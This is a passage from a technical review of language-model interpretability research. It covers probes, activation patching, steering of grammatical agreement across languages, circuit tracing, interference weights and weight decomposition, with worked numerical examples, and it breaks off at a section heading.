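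$$J_\ell(i) = \frac{|N_\ell(i) \cap N_{\ell+1}(i)|}{|N_\ell(i) \cup N_{\ell+1}(i)|}$$

Here $N_\ell(i)$ is the set of texts closest to text $i$ at layer $\ell$. If a text has ten neighbours at each layer and eight stay the same, $J$ is 8/12, or 0.67.

| Type of model | Depth of the sharpest bend | Late retention minus early retention |
|---|---|---|
| Embedders that read in both directions | 56% | +0.015 |
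| Embedders that read from left to right | 89% | +0.144 |
| Ordinary language models | 78% | +0.121 |

In the ordinary language models, the sharpest bend comes later than the layers that worked best for classification in the study by Odonnat and colleagues, in the part of the model where neighbourhoods are becoming more stable. The main directions of variation can therefore shift while most texts keep the same neighbours. For BERT-type embedders, the bend is near the middle, so where the change happens depends on both the measure and the type of model.

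Neighbour retention helped Jiang and colleagues predict which embedders would do well on standard tasks, but it didn't help them choose which layers to remove from a model. A third measure, based on how closely each layer's groups of texts resemble those at the last layer, worked better for that. A layer that stands out on one measure isn't necessarily important in any other sense.

### Giving the differences a linguistic meaning

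In the example with keys and doors, CKA couldn't distinguish shared nouns from shared number. Researchers can avoid this by choosing sentences that can be similar in only one way. Acevedo and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They made about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase.

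They then compared neighbours, checking whether originals that are close together at a given layer have partners that are also close together. The resulting similarity is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated sentences. For pairs with the same syntax, it was above 0.7 at every layer when the vectors preserved word order. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and lower again at the last layer.

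To find out whether the two kinds of information are separate, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence. The average should keep the shared syntax while the different meanings cancel out. For meaning, they averaged translations of a sentence into six languages. They could then remove the direction of an average $c$ from a sentence vector $x$:

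$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot c}{|c|^2}\, c$$

The table shows the effect on two tests, with the best score at any layer.

| What they removed | Identifying the part-of-speech sequence | Finding the paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The average for meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| The average for syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Removing meaning left syntax intact, and in this test removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find. In the comparison of neighbours, however, removing syntax made paraphrases less similar, especially in the central layers. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that syntax is easier to isolate than meaning. Part of that claim needs more evidence, because removing syntax had opposite effects on paraphrases in the two tests.

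The separate profiles are more convincing, but "syntax" here means a sequence of parts of speech. Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge that one sequence can correspond to several syntax trees, though the sequences they checked mostly had only one. For example, "The guard opened the box with a key" and "The guard opened the box with a lid" have the same sequence, but "with a key" describes the opening and "with a lid" describes the box. Parts of speech are also easy to read at the input, as they were in BERT. The flat profile therefore shows that word classes and their order remain available throughout DeepSeek-V3, but it doesn't show where the model determines which words belong together. The sentences also had at most ten words. Qwen2 and Gemma 3 gave broadly similar results, though in Gemma the similarity of paraphrases peaked earlier and then dipped.

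Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues argue in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* that standard similarity measures can show that two representations are alike but not why. They instead predict the distance between two sentence vectors from the linguistic features in which the sentences differ, such as tense or the type of relative clause. They consider a feature important at a layer if scrambling its values makes the predictions worse.

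Across 43 models, the predictions were best in the middle layers, where their rank correlation with the real distances was 0.5 to 0.7. Near the input and output it was about 0.2. In many models, the type and position of the relative clause mattered most in the middle layers. The profile for syntax in DeepSeek-V3 was flat, and the difference is probably because recognising a relative clause takes more than a list of word classes. The scores near the input may be low simply because Jalouzot and colleagues used only the last token's vector, which contains nothing about the rest of the sentence until attention brings it there.

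### How little of a model one prediction needs

CKA and intrinsic dimension measure how a set of vectors is arranged, so they aren't defined for a single sentence vector. They can show that two layers arrange a set of texts differently, but not that the representation of any particular sentence changed between them. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) instead looks, for each input, for a small part of the model that reproduces the full model's prediction.

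They treat a run of the model as a network of connections. Each connection carries a vector from one point to another, through an attention head, an MLP or the residual stream. With 100 tokens, 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, there are about five million connections. A connection's score is the size of its vector relative to all the vectors that arrive at the same point. Starting from the final hidden state, a search builds a trace by repeatedly adding the available connection with the highest score and making the connections that lead into it available, until the trace has a set number of connections.

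Kervadec and colleagues then ran the model with every other connection set to zero. If $P$ is the full model's prediction and $\hat{P}$ that of the trace, the error is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} \left| P(v) - \hat{P}(v) \right|$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. They repeated this for traces of 26 sizes, with ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and about 5,000 Wikipedia passages.

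The error fell in two phases. In the construction phase, as the trace grew from about 0.01% to 1% of the connections, every addition reduced the error substantially. At about 0.1%, the trace could already reproduce the most likely next word. At 1%, it could reproduce the words that make up the top 40% to 60% of the probability. In the refinement phase, beyond 1%, the error fell slowly, and recovering the less likely words required much larger traces.

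The 0.1% figure makes the models look sparser than they are. The trace is that small mainly because it leaves out nearly all of the attention connections, which make up over 99% of the total. In Qwen3-14B, about a fifth of the connections in the 0.1% trace belong to MLPs. In the example with five million connections, that would be roughly 1,000 of the 3,200 MLP steps.

About 80% of the connections in the 0.1% trace come from the early and early-middle layers, while the refinement phase adds more and more from later ones. The 0.1% trace also includes some later connections, which may turn the early layers' output into a prediction. This could explain the apparent conflict with the logit lens, which shows that the early layers' own predictions are very uncertain. Kervadec and colleagues see their phases as compatible with the stages of inference, though the phases describe the size of a trace,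 not a sequence of layers.

The search doesn't guarantee the smallest possible trace, and a large vector isn't always important. The researchers separately tested the traces by removing only a trace's MLP and attention connections from the full model. The prediction changed greatly once the trace contained more than about 0.01% of the connections, so the search does find connections that matter to the prediction.

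For two random passages, the sets of components in the 0.1% traces had an overlap of about 0.5, by the same formula as for neighbours. If each set had 100 components, they would share about 67. Kervadec and colleagues call the shared core "remarkably stable". The overlap is far greater than chance, but about a third of the components still differ from one passage to the next.

The amount of computation also varies between passages. Passages that needed larger traces in one model tended to need them in others, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.71. Rare next words generally needed larger traces than common ones. Uncertain predictions also tended to need larger traces, but the average correlation was only 0.22, which would account for about 5% of the variation in rank. The researchers don't give the range of trace sizes across passages, so we can't use a typical size to estimate how much of the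 model "The keys to the cabinet" would need. Unlike an attribution graph, a trace has no labelled features, so even from its exact size we couldn't tell whether the connections carried the plural of "keys" or just the expectation of a verb.

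## Whether models use what their layers encode

An accurate account of what a model's layers encode can still explain none of its predictions. Suppose that in "the keys to the cabinet", the hidden state of "cabinet" at some layer encodes that "keys" is plural, but along a direction that no later layer uses. A probe would find the plural there every time, but the model would choose between "is" and "are" in some other way. Researchers have investigated whether models use what they encode by comparing probe results with a model's behaviour, and by changing hidden states to see whether the output changes. Comparisons are easier, but only interventions can show that a model uses what a probe finds, and fewer than one in five of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed include one.

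### Readable trees and correct grammar

If models rely on the syntax trees that probes can read, models with more readable trees should do better on grammar tests. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3 and RoBERTa. They trained three syntax probes on each model: Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, an "orthogonal" variant that can only rotate and stretch the hidden states, and a probe that identifies which word each word depends on. They then compared the share of correct links in each probe's trees with the model's score on the BLiMP sentence pairs.

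The paper reports adjusted R², the share of the variation between models that the probe accounts for, corrected for chance. The correlations in the table are derived from those values.

| Probe | Adjusted R² | Correlation with BLiMP score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.049 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Orthogonal | 0.035 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Head word | −0.033 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that probing "does not at all" predict performance on grammar tests is too strong, however. With 32 models, a measured correlation of 0.28 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.1 and 0.6, and many of the models belong to the same few families. Even so, probe scores are not a good way to rank models.

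Probe scores are no better at predicting models' performance in separate areas of grammar. For subject-verb agreement, where syntax trees ought to matter a lot, the structural probe's adjusted R² was 0.007, and models with better trees did slightly worse. Only agreement between pronouns and the nouns they refer to, as in "teenagers" and "themselves", was significantly linked to probe scores. The researchers distrust even this link, because a control probe that measures only similarity between words, not syntax, significantly predicted the scores for irregular word forms.

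They also compared the probe and the model sentence by sentence, which is a better test of whether the trees explain individual predictions. For four difficult sets of sentence pairs, they checked whether the probe had found the link that determines the right answer, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, only one of the two was right in about 40% to 60% of cases. Two unrelated systems that are each right 70% of the time would disagree in 42% of cases, so the probe's success on a sentence was almost no help in predicting the model's.

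This doesn't prove that the models don't use syntax. They might use a different encoding of it from the one the probe reads, or use it at another layer. Agarwal and colleagues changed nothing inside the models, so they can't tell these possibilities apart.

### Grammaticality and analogies

People often write ungrammatical sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", so training a model to predict text doesn't teach it to give them very low probabilities. The model might still represent them internally as ungrammatical. To find out, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained linear probes on six models to tell the damaged copies from the originals.

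On three English benchmarks of real grammatical errors, the probe separated good sentences from bad ones better than the model's probabilities did. When both sentences were grammatical and only one was plausible, the probabilities did better. The probe also worked in languages it had not been trained on. In Gemma 2 9B, the probe scored a random acceptable Russian sentence above a random unacceptable one 65% of the time, compared with 47% for the probabilities. An exception was pairs of minimally different Dutch sentences, where the probabilities did better, 86% to 84%.

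Probe scores correlated with sentence probabilities at only 0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and benchmark. The hidden states therefore contain a distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that probability reflects only loosely. However, probability also depends on the topic and on how common the words are, so the correlation could be weak even if the model used grammaticality to predict every word. The comparison also favours the probe, because it learned from thousands of labelled examples.

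The gap seems much larger in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, where McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a model's answers to direct questions. One task used Latin sermons by Augustine, in which an expert had marked phrases that mirror each other, such as "health might be wounded" and "life might die". Given one phrase, the probe or the model ranked others by how well they matched it. The other task was to match stories that illustrate the same proverb. A score of 1 means all the correct matches came first.

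| Method | Mirrored phrases | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| The same model, answering a prompt | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, answering a prompt | 0.90 | 0.82 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that the small model encodes the mirrored phrases but can't use that knowledge in its answers. A simpler explanation is that the probe may have detected which phrases were neighbours. Mirrored phrases usually stand close together, and ranking the candidates by distance alone scored 0.98. The prompts removed this clue by listing the candidates in random order, but the hidden states could still contain traces of position. The small model may also have failed because scoring 20 candidates in a fixed format is hard for it, so the difference between 0.93 and 0.18 is poor evidence of unused knowledge.

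### Removing a property

To test directly whether a model uses a property, researchers can delete it from the hidden states and let the model continue. Rocchetti and Ferrara, in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, explain a standard method for this, iterative nullspace projection. It starts with a linear probe for the property, such as grammatical number. If $\theta$ is the list of the probe's weights, the method subtracts from each hidden state $h$ whatever lies along $\theta$:

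$$Ph = h - \frac{\theta^{T} h}{\theta^{T}\theta}\,\theta$$

After the projection, $\theta^{T}(Ph) = 0$ for every word, so this probe can no longer distinguish singular from plural. Other directions may also encode number, so the researcher trains a new probe on the projected states, removes its direction as well, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance.

In an invented example with two-entry vectors, "keys" is (3, 1), "key" is (−1, −3) and $\theta$ is (1, 1), so a positive sum of the entries means plural. The projection turns both vectors into (1, −1), removing the difference between them while keeping what they had in common.

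Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues named in 2021, uses this kind of removal to test behaviour. The model continues from the projected states, and the researcher measures how much its predictions change. The researcher needs to compare this change with the effect of removing as many random directions, because any damage can make predictions worse. If the model loses its preference for "are" only when grammatical number is removed, it was probably using number. A lack of change is harder to interpret, because the method removes only what a linear probe can find. If the researcher cleared number from a single position, later layers might also recover it from another word.

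Researchers can also reverse a property. Subtracting twice as much in the example turns "keys" into (−1, −3), which is the vector for "key". Rocchetti and Ferrara describe experiments of this kind with sentences like "The cat that chased the dog is sleeping". Researchers hide the verb "is" from the model, shift the hidden state of "cat" towards the plural, and check whether the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is". In a 2021 study by Tucker and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, such changes affected behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

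### Swapping and steering

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another sentence. The researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and saves its hidden states, then runs it on "The key to the cabinet" and inserts one of the saved states at the same layer and position. If $L$ stands for the model's score for a word, the effect is

$$\big(L_{\text{patched}}(\text{are}) - L_{\text{patched}}(\text{is})\big) - \big(L_{\text{original}}(\text{are}) - L_{\text{original}}(\text{is})\big)$$

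Repeating this at every layer and position produces a layer profile that shows where changing grammatical number affects the verb, rather than where a probe can decode the number.

Swapping a whole hidden state also transfers everything else it contains. Distributed alignment search avoids this by swapping only what lies along one direction $a$, a vector of length 1. If $b$ is the hidden state in the sentence being changed and $s$ the one from the other sentence, the new state is

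$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

Suppose "door" is (1, −5) in the invented example and $a$ points along (1, 1). Swapping the whole vector would turn "keys" into "door". Swapping only along $a$ turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3), so "keys" becomes "key". To find $a$, researchers freeze the model's weights and adjust the direction until the swaps make the model produce the word that fits the other sentence.

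Steering needs no second sentence. The researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction $v$ to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The researcher chooses the strength $\alpha$. Li and Subramani's steering experiment had this form, but they measured its effect only on their probes. The studies below measured the model's own predictions.

### A number signal in English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, examined how Google's Gemma 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used pairs of English sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. In one pair, the subject is "executive" or "executives", the relative clause begins "that embarrassed", and the matching verb is "has" or "have".

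Patching the subject noun in the early layers changed the model's choice of verb. In the middle layers, words between the subject and the verb also carried the subject's number. This information reached the last position mainly at layer 13, about three quarters of the way up, through a single attention head. That head attends broadly to the words before the verb rather than mainly to the subject, so the number probably travels partly through the words in between. The flat probe profiles for inflection could not show where this transfer happens in "The keys to the cabinet".

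The head's outputs for singular and plural subjects differed mainly along one direction. A single neuron in the same layer's MLP reads this direction and promotes plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

With Spanish sentences, patching pointed to the same head. Ferrando and Costa-jussà then added the direction they had found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, and the model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction from the head's output on sentences with plural subjects made the model switch to singular verbs. In one example of adding the direction, the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue" disappeared from the ten most likely words and the plurals "son" and "eran" appeared, while common words such as "de", "en" and "y" stayed.

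They found a similar head in two other Gemma models. In one of them, Gemma 2 2B, steering completely reversed the preference only for plural subjects. All three models come from one developer, and English and Spanish are related, so the study can't establish how common such a shared signal is.

### More languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied 23 languages in Llama 3 8B and in Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set:

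$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder misses. For each language and grammatical property, such as past tense, they trained a probe on the middle layer and found the 32 features that influenced the probe most. For some properties, the overlap in these features between languages reached about 50%. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

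Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered average probe accuracy in Llama to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it almost as much, to 64%. But these figures measure the probes' accuracy, and Llama's own predictions might not have changed at all.

In a second experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues had the models translate between English, French, German and Turkish while holding one feature at an artificially high value, with 64 examples in each setting. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation and rarely affected the other properties. For some properties, though, changing one feature was often not enough to alter the translation. Some features with a strong effect on the probes also had no comparable effect on the text the models produced.

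In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads in five families of models and 29 languages. They found that the same heads tended to matter in languages whose verbs change with the subject, such as Spanish, but mattered much less in languages whose verbs don't, such as Swedish. English fell in between, and was closer to the first group in the third person singular, the one case where most English verbs change. This suggests that models use the same components for a grammatical operation in languages that need it, not just in languages that are similar overall.

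Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this sharing more directly by learning a direction in one language and using it for swaps in others. They covered 15 languages, four models and three constructions. The swaps worked across languages significantly better than in control tests, and better still between languages with similar syntax. Information also moved through the layers as it did in Gemma, with swaps effective at early words in the early layers, at mid-sentence words in the middle layers, and at the last position in later layers.

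### Averaging over many pairs

Swapping a state in one pair of sentences explains one prediction. Researchers turn this into a general claim by repeating the swap on many pairs and averaging the effects. For attention head $h$ in layer $\ell$, one of the measures that Gidi and colleagues used is

$$M(\ell, h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( L_{\text{patched}}^{(i)} - L_{\text{original}}^{(i)} \right)$$

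where $L^{(i)}$ is the score of the verb form that the swap should promote in prompt $i$. They used 50 prompts for each contrast, such as first person against third person.

An average effect, like an average layer number, can be the same even when the effects on individual prompts are very different. An average effect of 2 could mean that the head adds 2 to the score on every prompt, or that it adds 6 on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the others. Brinkmann and colleagues avoided part of this problem by counting how many translations changed, which is more informative about individual sentences than a mean score.

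The way of averaging can also change the conclusion. In their other measure, Gidi and colleagues divide the average effect on the contrast between two verb forms by the average size of that contrast, so prompts with a large contrast count for more. If a swap recovers 5 of 10 points on one prompt and 2 of 2 on another, their method gives 7/12, or 58%, while averaging the two percentages gives 75%. Similarity between languages was higher with this measure than with the simple average, probably because it isolates the choice between two verb forms. The estimate of how much languages share therefore depends on the measure used.

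The choice of prompts limits the claim further. Gidi and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their results can't explain its errors. The prompts followed the template "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense", and the researchers acknowledge that the same heads may not matter in ordinary sentences.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) shows how much variation an average can hide within a single family of English constructions. In these constructions, a phrase appears away from its usual place. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end there. "I know that the man liked" is incomplete without another word, such as "him". The researchers learned a direction in Pythia models that carries this difference and tested it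 on seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked".

Directions learned from some constructions also worked on others, and on average over 400 test sentences per construction, they worked significantly better there than on two control tasks. This is good evidence that the model uses a partly shared representation. But the effect was weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, even within the same construction. Standard accounts of this grammar don't make that distinction. Relative clauses shared less with the other constructions. Directions learned from one-clause sentences lost much of their effect at the first verb of two-clause sentences and regained it only towards the second verb.

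Boguraev and colleagues summarised each position by the layer with the highest average effect. Like the expected layer in probing studies, this summary can't show whether different sentences depend on different layers.

### States the model never enters

The main objection to these experiments is that an intervention may push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. In the invented example, every noun is either singular or plural, so the vector left after removing number, (1, −1), belongs to no noun. Steering "keys" by −10 times (1, 1) gives (−7, −9), far beyond any real singular. The model's reaction to such vectors may reveal little about how it processes ordinary text. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that steering usually required values outside the range they had observed, and that extreme values often made the model produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated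 endlessly.

This objection applies less to swapping, because the values come from real sentences, but a learned direction can still mislead. Makelov and colleagues described the problem in 2023. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 2 for plurals and −2 for singulars, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in real text, though a positive value would make the model favour "are". Swapping along the direction (1, 1) from "keys", (2, 0), into "key", (−2, 0), gives (0, 2), and the model switches to "are". A researcher would conclude that the model uses this direction to choose the verb, although neither entry affects that choice in normal use.

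One reply is that the effects are too precise to be mere damage. A damaged model should produce nonsense, but steering Gemma in Spanish switched verbs between singular and plural and left most of the other likely words unchanged. This is convincing evidence against random damage, but it doesn't rule out a hidden route like the one in the example, which would also produce a precise effect.

Control tests are another way to check whether training has found a direction that the model uses. The multilingual study by Boguraev and colleagues borrowed the idea of random labels from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. A direction that switches between "is" and "are" should not also switch between unrelated words such as "dog" and "run" after the same subjects. The effects on these random labels were much weaker than the effects across languages. Success on new constructions and languages also makes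 it less likely that training found a trick that works only for one set of sentences, though languages could share a route that the model does not normally use.

The best reply is to check how the model behaves without intervention. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found their direction in the head's outputs on unaltered sentences, without training it to change the verb. They also measured the layer 13 neuron's response to those outputs, which was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones across the dataset. The model therefore writes and reads this signal for grammatical number in normal operation, at least on sentences of this type.

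## When explanations of single predictions add up to a global account

The number signal that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in Gemma helps choose the verb in one type of sentence. A general account of agreement would also have to cover questions, lists and every other construction in which a verb has a subject. Researchers could build one by explaining many single predictions and combining the explanations, but this can fail if the model does the same task differently on different prompts, or if the parts that explain one prediction interfere with those that explain another.

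### One task, several circuits

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt in the indirect object identification task. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", the model should continue with "Mary".

Their method explains why each attention head attends where it does, which attribution graphs leave out. Suppose a head at token $d$ attends to token $s$. Before the softmax, its attention score is

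$$x_d^{T}\,\Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the two tokens' hidden states, and $\Omega$ is a matrix computed from the head's weights. The right-hand side splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. A pair raises the score if one token's vector points along $u_k$ and the other's along $v_k$. Because hidden states are sums of contributions from earlier components, each term can be split into those components' shares. Franco and colleagues call one component's share along one direction a signal. They remove the most influential signals until the head stops attending to $s$, add the removed signals to the circuit, and repeat this for the attention heads that produced them.

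They used prompts with 15 wordings and both orders of the two names, and measured how many signals the circuits shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia 160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups, mostly according to the prompts' wording.

The two GPT-2 groups rely on different cues. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name in the pair. Four heads mark "Kelly" as a second item, another head writes the same feature into "to", and a later head matches the two and copies "Kelly" to the output. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, so the second-item mark can't identify it. The same later head instead relies on more general cues about parallel and repeated words. A list of the important heads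 would include that head in both cases without showing that it relies on different cues.

The groups are better established than this description of the cues, because the grouping doesn't depend on the descriptions of the signals. A language model wrote those descriptions, and only 63% of them for GPT-2 and 31% for Gemma 2 2B passed a statistical test of whether they fitted the text better than chance.

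If a model has several circuits for one task, an average circuit may describe none of them. Suppose the model uses connections A, B, C and D on half of the prompts, and A, B, E and F on the other half. A researcher who keeps only the connections found on most prompts gets A and B, which can't do the task on any prompt. Keeping all six gives a larger circuit than any the model uses. The mean layer in probing studies can mislead in the same way. Franco and colleagues avoid the problem by representing each group with a circuit from one real prompt, the one closest on average to the others in its group.

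They also tested the multilingual model mGPT in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, because components shared by several languages often received language-specific signals. This qualifies the evidence from Gidi and colleagues that the same heads matter for agreement in many languages, since the same head can respond to different information in each language.

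### Connections that hold on every prompt

Another approach is to skip single prompts and read the connections between features directly from the weights. In a transcoder like the one Ameisen and colleagues trained, every feature writes to the residual stream along fixed directions and reads from it along another. If feature $s$ writes the vector $d_s$ and a later feature $t$ reads along $r_t$, the connection between them is

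$$V_{s \to t} = r_t \cdot d_s$$

On a particular prompt, $s$ contributes $a_s V_{s \to t}$ to $t$, where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$. The activation changes with the prompt, but the virtual weight $V_{s \to t}$ doesn't. This covers only the direct route through the residual stream, since routes through attention depend on where the heads attend. A list of virtual weights therefore seems to be what a global account needs.

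Many connections between features are meaningless. A vector with 256 entries has room for only 256 directions at right angles to each other, so thousands of features have to overlap. Two overlapping features have a connection even if they are unrelated. If they are never active together, the connection never affects the output, so removing it would not reduce the training loss. Researchers call these connections interference, and they use the same term for connections that affect the output without helping the model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

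Their correction weights each connection by how often the two features are active together. In its simplest form, called expected residual attribution, it is

$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{s \to t} = V_{s \to t}\; \mathbb{E}\big[a_s\, \mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when $t$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over a large body of text. In an invented example, a "plural noun" feature has a connection of 0.5 to a "plural subject" feature and 0.9 to an "Arabic script" feature. If "plural noun" has an activation of 4 on the 1% of tokens where "plural subject" is also active, the first connection becomes $0.5 \times 4 \times 0.01 = 0.02$. If "plural noun" and "Arabic script" are never active together, the second becomes 0.

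This correction makes the result depend on the text used for the average, so the result no longer comes from the weights alone. The correction also discards important inhibitory connections, because a feature that reliably switches another one off is seldom active at the same time as the feature it suppresses.

### Interference in a one-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues could only suggest that the unused connections were interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out all of the connections, about 331 million, between input tokens, positions, features and output tokens.

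For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the largest direct connection from "IN" to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so the problem can't come from a mislabelled feature.

The top candidate is " Mrs" for the direct route through the model, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. The model predicts "E" because it is the only candidate that gets a fairly high score from all three.

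Turner and colleagues scored each connection in two ways. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss, or prediction error, rises on average when they remove the connection. This is the more direct measure, but it is expensive to compute. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output, whether for better or worse:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists the amount the connection adds to each output token's score, and $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance of these amounts, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A connection that adds the same amount to every score has no effect, and one that raises only the score of a very unlikely token has almost none. By this measure, "utions" falls far down the list of connections from "IN", and "E" rises to second place.

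The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful. A connection's size alone was an unreliable guide. The largest connections led to sensible predictions for a feature that responds to Chinese text. But for a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code, the largest positive connections came from positions in the text, and a second route through attention almost cancelled them. A researcher who looked only at the first route would have concluded that the feature depends on position.

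The least effective connections were easy to remove:

| Connections kept | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

An increase of 0.07 lowers the probability of the correct token by about 7% on average. But 15% of 331 million is about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the model. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, would preserve 90% of the total benefit, if removing many at once has no further effects.

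Removing interference makes individual connections easier to read but doesn't produce a short description of the model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the units are wrong, and that describing the same computation in terms of, say, parts of speech instead of separate tokens would take fewer connections. They also found that a single connection typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, even though its size is the same on every prompt.

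### A condition for adding explanations together

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights themselves instead of the vectors that pass through the model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{T}$$

Each piece $U_c V_c^{T}$ reads from the direction $V_c$ and writes to the direction $U_c$. The pieces and a small remainder add up to the original weights, so the explanation describes the model itself rather than a replacement network. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token of an input, and those pieces are the start of a local explanation.

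Suppose the pieces in $S_1$ explain the output on input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain the output on $x_2$. If $\theta_i$ stands for piece $i$ and $f(x \mid \theta)$ for the output of a model with weights $\theta$, the two explanations can be combined only if

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big)$$

$$f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_2} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big)$$

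A model that contains both sets of pieces must still produce both outputs. For example, if $S_1$ explains the prediction "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and $S_2$ explains the prediction "is" after "The guard with the keys", then a model with both sets should still predict "are" in the first case and "is" in the second.

Sets of pieces can each reproduce the model's output on their own input without adding up to a global account. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with an imaginary decomposition that works like a lookup table. For every input $x$, someone invents a piece $\theta_x$ that gives the right output on $x$, and declares it necessary only for $x$. One more piece makes the pieces sum to the original weights. Every local explanation is then perfect and consists of a single piece, but the pieces contain nothing about how the model works, because inventing them requires knowing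 only its outputs.

A small invented model illustrates the failure. It multiplies each entry of the input by the matching weight in (2, 3) and adds the results, so the input (1, 1) gives 5 and (1, 2) gives 8. The lookup table explains the first output with the piece (5, 0) and the second with (0, 4), which leaves the piece (−3, −1) over. The table shows what happens to the input (1, 1), for which only the first piece is supposed to matter.

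| Pieces kept | Combined weights | Output (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | (2, 3) | 5 |
| First only | (5, 0) | 5 |
| First and second | (5, 4) | 9 |
| First and leftover | (2, −1) | 1 |

The explanation passes if a researcher removes both "unnecessary" pieces but fails if she removes only one. The third row is the aggregation test. The combined weights also fail on the other input, giving 13 instead of 8.

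Bushnaq and colleagues require that the model's output stay nearly the same when they remove any combination of the unnecessary pieces, wholly or partly. They can't try every combination, so during training they test random ones and search for the most damaging.

### The test on a language model

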